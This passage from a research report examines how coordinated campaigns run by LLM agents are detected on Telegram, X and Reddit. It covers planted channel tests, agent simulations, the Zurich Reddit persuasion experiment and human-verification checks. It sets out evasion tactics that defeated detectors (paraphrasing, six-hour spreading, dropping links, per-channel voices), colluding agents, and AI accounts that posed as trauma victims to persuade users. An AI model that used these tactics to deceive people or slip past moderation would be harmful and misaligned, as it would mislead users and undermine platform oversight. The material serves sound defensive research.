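| Synchrony | Posts in the same two-minute interval, more often than the channels' activity predicts |
| Similar wording | Posts with nearly the same words within six hours |
| Similar meaning | Posts with nearly the same meaning within six hours, in either language |

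Only the detectors for synchrony and shared links can work without the text of the messages. The detector for similar meaning uses a small language model to convert each post into a list of numbers, so that a post and its translation get similar lists.

Channels that cover the same events publish many similar posts, and in early tests large news channels outranked the campaigns. The detectors that count matching posts therefore adjust for how much each channel publishes:

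strength of a tie = matches / √(n₁ × n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts by the two channels. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

Suppose each campaign post matches exactly one post in every other campaign channel, and the cover posts match nothing. Two channels that each publish 14 posts a day, four of them for the campaign, have a tie of 4/14, or 0.29. Five such ties give a score of 1.43. In a quiet campaign, the tie is 1/11, or 0.09, and five ties give a score of 0.45.

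### Results on real data

The table gives the AUC of each detector for six of the 20 designs. The last column gives the average number of campaign channels among the ten channels that the meaning detector ranked highest. Each of the six campaigns had ten channels.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Similar wording | Similar meaning | Members in top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
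| Copied text, within five minutes, with link | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Paraphrases, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Paraphrases, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Paraphrases, over six hours, with link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Quiet, paraphrased rumours, over six hours | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
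| Quiet, rumours in each channel's own voice, over six hours | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.3 |

Across all the designs, synchrony had an AUC of 0.95–0.97 when the campaign posted within five minutes and 0.42–0.54 when it took six hours. We would expect this difference if the channels posted at random moments within those periods. Two channels posting within five minutes of each other would share a two-minute interval about a third of the time, or roughly 20 times over the 56 campaign posts of a two-week test. With six hours to post, they would share one about once in 180 posts, so probably never during the test. A wider interval would not help much, because the average channel in the data posted about 30 times a day and would often coincide with the campaign by chance.

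The shared-link detector was perfect when the posts contained a common link and no better than guessing when they did not. Some other AUCs were below 0.5, presumably because real news channels often repeat the same agency text or react to the same event within minutes.

The meaning detector had an AUC of 1.00 for all 18 campaigns with four posts per channel a day, including those that mixed English and Russian. The wording detector was less reliable, and its AUC fell to 0.63 for a campaign of five channels. Each channel's score comes from its best five ties, and a channel in a group of five has only four possible partners, compared with nine in a group of ten.

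### Why the quiet campaigns disappeared

For one quiet campaign, only one of the meaning detector's ten highest-ranked channels was a true member on average, even though the detector's AUC was 0.94. With up to 195 real channels in the test, that AUC means about 12 of them outranked the average campaign channel. For the other quiet campaign, about 25 did.

The scores calculated above help explain this result. In one week of July, the median score among the real channels measured was 0.14, but one in ten scored above 0.44. A campaign with four posts a day would score about 1.43, far above most real channels. A quiet campaign would score about 0.45, which would make it hard to distinguish from the highest-scoring real channels. These estimates are rough because some paraphrases would fail to match and some cover posts would match by accident.

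When the meaning detector found 80% of a campaign's members, it also flagged at most 0.3% of real channels if the campaign was loud, but 16.6% if the campaign was quiet and each channel wrote in its own voice. If 1% of a platform's channels belonged to a campaign, at least 73% of the flagged channels would be members in the loud case, but only about 5% in the quiet case.

### Which real channels the detectors flagged

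At the threshold that found 80% of the quiet campaign's members, the meaning detector's false alarm rate varied by type of channel. It wrongly flagged 30% of channels with an "alternative geopolitics" perspective, 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, 27% of Iran-aligned channels, 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli channels.

The wording detector had a different bias. During the war between Iran and Israel, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 56% of the open-source intelligence channels, but 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. The Israeli group is small, but its change from no channels flagged to most of them suggests that these detectors flag whichever channels are repeating the same sources at the time, rather than consistently disadvantaging one political side. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore recommend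 checking errors for each community and having people review the results.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct detections. The researchers know who belongs to the campaigns they created, but not whether any of the 195 real channels secretly coordinate. State-aligned outlets that repeat one another could be following common instructions or just copying the news.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also point out that their campaign channels were only two weeks old, while real operators often use older accounts, combine several strategies and adapt when platforms detect them. The cover posts responded mostly to headlines from Russian state media, which may have made them less varied than real cover posts. The data contain only English and Russian channels, so they leave out the large Israeli outlets on Telegram, which publish in Hebrew.

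None of the five detectors compared which posts the channels forwarded, which is a more important gap for this topic. The study therefore did not test the Telegram equivalent of the co-retweet networks that researchers use on X. On real data, its evidence about interaction structure is limited to posting times and shared links.

### The same campaigns inside a simulation

The researchers also simulated the Telegram channels, replaying the real messages of 20 official and state-media channels and using Qwen2.5-72B to run 100 others. Each channel run by the model was based on a real one, with its description, eight sample posts, usual activity and favourite sources. Every hour, the model read a feed of recent messages and decided what to write and which posts to forward.

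As on Moltbook, the agents' instructions strongly affected how they interacted. In early trials, small changes in the prompt's wording moved the share of forwarded messages from 2% to 24%, compared with about 10% in the real data, so the researchers set the rate themselves rather than leaving it to the model.

The simulated channels posted more about the conflict when the war began, although they received no notice that it had started. Their daily count of messages about the conflict had a correlation of 0.86 with the real count, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model. But their count only roughly doubled on the first day of the war, while the real count rose more than tenfold.

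The agents also forwarded the same posts as each other more often than real channels did. In the simulation, 3.2% of cascades reached four or more channels, compared with 1.1% in the real data, and the largest reached 12 channels instead of six. Real channels keep returning to familiar sources, whereas the agents chose posts by their content. The simulation had 1,484 different pairs of forwarder and source, compared with 679 in the real data. Large cascades and a lack of habitual sources could be structural signs of LLM agents, or they could be peculiar to this model and prompt.

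No detector worked in the simulation. The meaning detector, which had found the same kind of paraphrase campaign perfectly in real data, had an AUC between 0.57 and 0.61. To find 80% of the campaign's members, it also had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels.

The main reason was that the simulated channels' posts were too similar. Their median score for similar meaning was 6.1, about 40 times the median of 0.14 for real channels. A score of 6.1 means more than one match per post with each of five other channels.

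The campaign channels in the simulation also published more cover posts, about 45 a day instead of ten, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis could not fully separate the two effects. But the similar background was probably enough by itself, because even with ten cover posts a day, the campaign posts would have contributed about 1.43 to a channel's score, far below 6.1.

The researchers warn that as more people write with language models, real platforms could become harder to monitor in the same way. That could happen, but the simulation exaggerates the effect because one model wrote for all 100 channels in response to the same headlines. People who use the same model still differ in what they want it to write.

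### A campaign that spread without forwards

In some simulated runs, the researchers let about five ordinary agents see each campaign channel's posts. These agents forwarded campaign posts at most five times per run, but ordinary agents published 24 to 50 posts of their own that restated the campaign's claims. When no ordinary agent could see the campaign, none restated its claims.

A record of who forwarded whom would therefore have missed nearly all of the campaign's influence. In the paraphrase runs, the meaning detector flagged 11 of the 15 channels that had repeated the claims, but also about half of the others. This weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that a detector is especially likely to mistake persuaded channels for campaign members.

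A larger simulator does not yet help with detection. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the *Science* article, put 1,000 campaign agents among 10,000 simulated civilians. The campaigns shifted the civilians' average opinions by 0.13 to 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The study did not test detectors, and its score for coordinated posting was 1.000 in every campaign run in the main experiments, so the score can't show whether some campaigns hid their coordination better than others.

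### Agents that share a goal

The Telegram campaigns followed a schedule written by researchers. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) asked whether agents with a common goal would coordinate without such a schedule. They ran 50 agents, all using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, for 50 rounds in a simulated social network similar to X.

Ten agents had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. In the first condition, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew the names of their nine teammates. In the third, they also suggested tactics every five rounds, and an additional agent combined the suggestions into a plan. Orlando and colleagues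 ran each condition three times.

| Measurement among campaign agents | Goal only | Know teammates | Plan together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Density | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clustering | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of re-shared posts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
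| Similarity of original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Average size of cascades | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

The 82% may be the most interesting figure because it is far above chance. Nine of the 49 other accounts are teammates, so an agent that re-shared at random would choose a teammate about 18% of the time. The agents did not know who their teammates were, but they were looking for posts that supported the candidate or used the hashtag, and their teammates probably wrote most of those.

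Giving agents their teammates' names increased most of the traces almost as much as having them plan together did. Orlando and colleagues conclude that awareness alone can produce strong coordination. According to the main text, the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but according to the appendix, the prompt for this condition added "explicit instructions for coordination". The comparison therefore can't show the effect of the names alone.

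The rise in reciprocity is also less informative than it looks. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and the published figures seem consistent only if density is the share of pairs with a link in at least one direction. In that case, the agents made about 51% of all possible directed links when they knew only their goal and 67% when they knew their teammates. If those links were placed at random, about 51% and 67% of them would be reciprocated, close to the measured 56% and 68%.

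For detection, the comparison with ordinary agents matters more than the differences between conditions. The similarity of re-shared posts was at least 0.28 among campaign agents, compared with 0.11 among ordinary ones. But the ordinary agents came from two opposing camps, so about half of all pairs were political opponents. If opponents re-shared none of the same posts and the 0.11 is an average over all pairs, similarity within each camp would be about 0.23. Sincere supporters of the candidate might therefore have looked much more like the campaign than the average suggests.

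Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that ten agents can quickly form nearly all possible links, that they used only one model and one hashtag, and that three runs are too few to detect small differences. In a network of millions, a group that linked 89% of its pairs would stand out, whereas accounts in the fox8 botnet followed only about 1% of the botnet's other accounts.

### Whether coordination must leave a trace

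Coordination that has any effect must change what some of the accounts do, but the change may not show up in the structure of their interactions. Ten Telegram channels can spread a rumour to their own subscribers without ever forwarding one another's posts, and the only link between them may be what they write. The simulated agents on X had to make one hashtag popular, so they re-shared the same posts. Structural detectors should therefore work better against campaigns that try to make something look popular than against those that only repeat a message from many sources.

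Agents can also coordinate by doing different things. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), an analysis of the "Collusion Wiki" incident, separated the agents into two moderately distinct groups. One communicated more, while the other made far more revisions and was more central in the network. A detector that looks only for accounts with similar behaviour could find each group without detecting that the two groups worked together.

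Collecting data for longer would help rule out chance as the cause of a small similarity, but not shared interests, because channels that rely on the same news agency also publish similar posts week after week. If a swarm learned to imitate such a group closely enough, no one could tell from its public activity who controlled it.

The meaning detector partly preserves the advantage that Schroeder and colleagues wanted, since it can find similar posts without deciding whether they are true. But it measures agreement, which can be legitimate. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* describes the target as "statistically unlikely consensus", which fits what this detector finds better than "coordination" does. A platform would need a null model of how much people who follow the same news normally agree.

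Hiding may also make a campaign less effective, although Antonakaki and Ioannidis write that an operator loses nothing by rewording posts, spreading them out and dropping links. Half of all forwards in the data happened within about two hours of the original post, so a campaign that takes six hours may be too late for breaking news. A quiet campaign would need four times as many channels with an audience to match a loud one. The study does not measure these disadvantages, because the planted channels never had to attract subscribers.

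## How Reddit and X check suspected bots

The channels planted in the Telegram data repeated one another's claims, which left some evidence for structural detectors. A few accounts that converse at a human pace and never act on the same targets leave even less. Researchers ran such accounts on Reddit for four months, and Reddit learned of the experiment only after the researchers disclosed it.

### The Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView

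On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without telling anyone. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the accounts as semi-automated. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies to a post, another model picked the best, and a researcher checked that it was harmless. The reply typically appeared after a delay of about 15 minutes.

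The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that the team used 34 accounts, of which Reddit removed 21. If all 34 were equally active, each posted about once every two days. If the remaining 13 wrote everything, each posted about once a day. Many genuine users post more than once a day.

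The accounts also left little evidence of coordination. Accounts that sell likes must act on the same targets, but the team chose only one reply for each post, so its accounts did not need to overlap in this way. Being active in the same community did not distinguish them from its thousands of regular users.

People also responded well to the accounts. In the two more successful versions of the experiment, 17% and 18% of the comments earned a delta, compared with 3% of comments by ordinary users. These rates exclude posts that were later deleted, more than half of the 1,061 the team answered, so the true rates may differ. But a detector that looked for unanswered contact would hardly have picked out these accounts, which together collected over 10,000 karma points, Reddit's measure of reputation.

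Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, a recall of 62%, which is surprisingly high for accounts that posted so rarely. According to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, the researchers said that Reddit's automated spam filters had "shadowbanned" these accounts, so other users could no longer see their posts. It is unclear what triggered the filters, and it may have been something outside the interactions, such as the accounts' age or internet addresses. Finding the 21 accounts did not lead Reddit to the other 13. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said neither the company nor the moderators had known about the experiment beforehand. According to the draft, no user ever raised the suspicion that AI had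 written the comments.

The moderators found out because the researchers contacted them, which Ho (2025) describes as a planned disclosure step. The moderators told the community on 26 April 2025 and listed the accounts still active. Some accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Reddit banned the remaining accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish.

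Because the operator sent the moderators a list of its accounts, we know, as in the South Korean case, which accounts it ran without judging their behaviour. Operators who want to stay hidden don't send such lists, so nobody knows how many similar accounts have gone unnoticed.

### What prompts a check on Reddit

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would ask some accounts to show that a person is behind them. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* gives posting speed as one possible trigger for the request. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) mentions account-level signals and how quickly an account writes or posts. The announcement, Reddit (2026), also mentions AI web agents. It gives no thresholds, presumably because bot operators could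 then stay below them.

Posting speed would probably not have exposed accounts that commented about once a day or less, but writing speed might have if Reddit measures how users enter text in the comment box. Reddit can also record the kind of mouse and keyboard behaviour that identified every visitor in the experiment by Kang and colleagues.

Reddit says it also fights spam by checking accounts as soon as they are created and by using language models to find coordinated behaviour that older systems missed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*).

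Openly automated accounts get a label instead. Developers can register them, and their profiles then carry the tag "[App]". Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that the tag has appeared on profiles since 31 March. Labelling makes detection easier, because a detector only has to find undeclared automation and no longer has to determine whether a news bot is harmless.

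An account that fails the check may face restrictions. For now, Reddit relies on passkeys and Face ID, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. A passkey is a cryptographic key stored on a phone, computer or security device, which the owner usually unlocks with a face scan, a fingerprint or a PIN.

Reddit expects checks to be rare, but its published figures don't show how many people it asked for verification or how many passed, so we can't use them to work out how often its suspicions were wrong. In March it was removing an average of 100,000 accounts a day. By July its updated systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. If the two figures are comparable, most of the removed accounts never posted or commented, so Reddit can't have identified those accounts by whom they interacted with. PPC Land's *Reddit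 at 21* reports that Reddit also cancels nearly 2 million inauthentic votes every day.

### The liveness check on X

X introduced a similar check in October 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* that X sends the check to accounts whose activity suggests a bot may be running them, but does not specify which activity. The user can submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint recognition. X also plans to let users wave a hand in front of the camera instead.

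*Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) defines liveness detection as a test of whether the system is capturing a real person who is there at that moment or a substitute such as a photograph. The test can show that somebody was there when the check took place, but it was not designed to show who writes the account's posts.

### How accurate a flag has to be

Banning a genuine user does far more damage than asking her to look at her phone, so a platform can send checks on weaker evidence than it needs for bans. If p is the probability that a flagged account is a bot, acting on the flag is worthwhile when

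p / (1 − p) > (c + f × C) / (s × H)

H is the harm a bot does if the platform leaves it alone, and s is the share of bots the action stops. C is the harm of locking out a genuine user, f is the share of genuine users locked out, and c is the nuisance of the check itself.

Suppose locking out one person is as bad as leaving 20 bots alone, and the nuisance of a check is a tenth of the harm of one bot. Then H is 1, C is 20 and c is 0.1. A ban involves no check, so its c is 0.

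| Action | Bots stopped (s) | Genuine users locked out (f) | Lowest p that justifies it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Check | 60% | 1% | 33% |
| Check that more people fail or refuse | 60% | 5% | 65% |
| Check that most bots' operators can pass | 10% | 1% | 75% |

The first check is worthwhile even if two out of three flagged accounts belong to people. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the advantage over a ban shrinks when real users refuse the check or bot operators learn to pass it. A detector whose flags are right only 16% of the time, as in the first section's base-rate example, would be too inaccurate for any of these checks.

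A check therefore suits signals that are suggestive but often wrong, such as regular posting times, which people who use scheduling tools also have. Facebook's temporary block on likes for accounts that CopyCatch flagged was also milder than a ban, but a check gives a wrongly flagged user a way to correct the mistake.

### Privacy, anonymity and assistive software

Reddit promises that its check will not reveal a user's real identity to Reddit, or the user's Reddit activity to the company that does the checking. It prefers not to use government identity documents, but says that countries such as the UK and Australia require it to. X's options vary more in what users must provide. Face ID compares faces on the phone and gives the app only the result, whereas a selfie video gives X a recording of the user's face.

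Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026) reports that Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian doubted the site's users would accept face scans. Those with the most reason to refuse are probably the people who most need anonymity, such as someone describing abuse or criticising an authoritarian government. They have to trust a promise of privacy before they can benefit from it. If they refuse, the platform cannot distinguish them from bot operators who are unable to pass the check.

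Reddit also plans to make people log in before they can read the site. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) reports that Huffman gave unauthorised scraping and automated traffic as a key reason. Requiring logins could give Reddit's detectors a record of what each account reads as well as what it posts.

Reddit's March announcement doesn't mention assistive software. People who dictate posts, or use a program that expands abbreviations into whole phrases, may fill a comment box much faster than typists. People who paste in comments drafted with ChatGPT may also do so, and Reddit allows this unless a particular community forbids it. A detector based on writing speed would tend to flag all these people repeatedly because they use the same software every day, so checks would burden them much more than the single interruption the formula assumes. Some disabled people may also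 find it hard to record a selfie video or wave at a camera, so a platform that offers only one kind of check will lock more of them out.

### What a passed check leaves open

Before the announcement, Huffman said in an interview that Face ID or Touch ID proves that a person is there, or "gets you pretty far". In the announcement, Reddit is more cautious about passkeys, saying they prove only that "a human probably did something". They do not show whether the same person has already passed the check for another account, so Reddit also mentions World ID, a service that uses biometrics to confirm that someone is a distinct individual without asking for a name.

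The table shows how both kinds of check would probably work on several kinds of account if the platform let each person verify only one account.

| Account | Passkey or Face ID | One verified account per individual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam bot that nobody supervises | Fails | Fails |
| Many accounts with one operator | Operator can pass for all of them | Operator can pass for one |
| Troll farm | Staff can pass for all accounts | Each employee can pass for one |
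| LLM agent that posts for its owner | Owner passes | Owner passes |
| Real user's account hijacked by a browser extension | Owner passes | Owner passes |

The Zurich accounts belong in the second row. A researcher reviewed every comment, so someone was there to unlock a phone, and one person could have done it for all 34 accounts. A limit of one account per person would have made the experiment much harder to run. But it would also affect people who keep a second account to discuss their health or politics, and Reddit has not proposed it.

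The fourth row is the person from the first section who hands her account to an LLM agent. Web agents can prompt a check on Reddit, but she can pass it herself and let the agent go on posting. Huffman writes that Reddit is currently focused on making sure there is "a real, live human behind the accounts", and she meets that standard. Yet in the same announcement he tells users to assume that they are talking to a human unless a label indicates otherwise, and in her case they would be talking to a program. Reddit could require an "[App]" label for accounts that an agent mostly runs, but to enforce the rule it would have to identify those accounts from their behaviour.

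Checks could also make the detectors that trigger them less accurate. A platform might use the results as training labels and count accounts that pass as human. Any agent whose owner had passed the check for it would then be labelled human, and the detector would learn to treat its behaviour as normal. Repeating the check when an account's behaviour changes would catch some accounts whose operator had changed, but an agent that was posting before the first check would show no such change.
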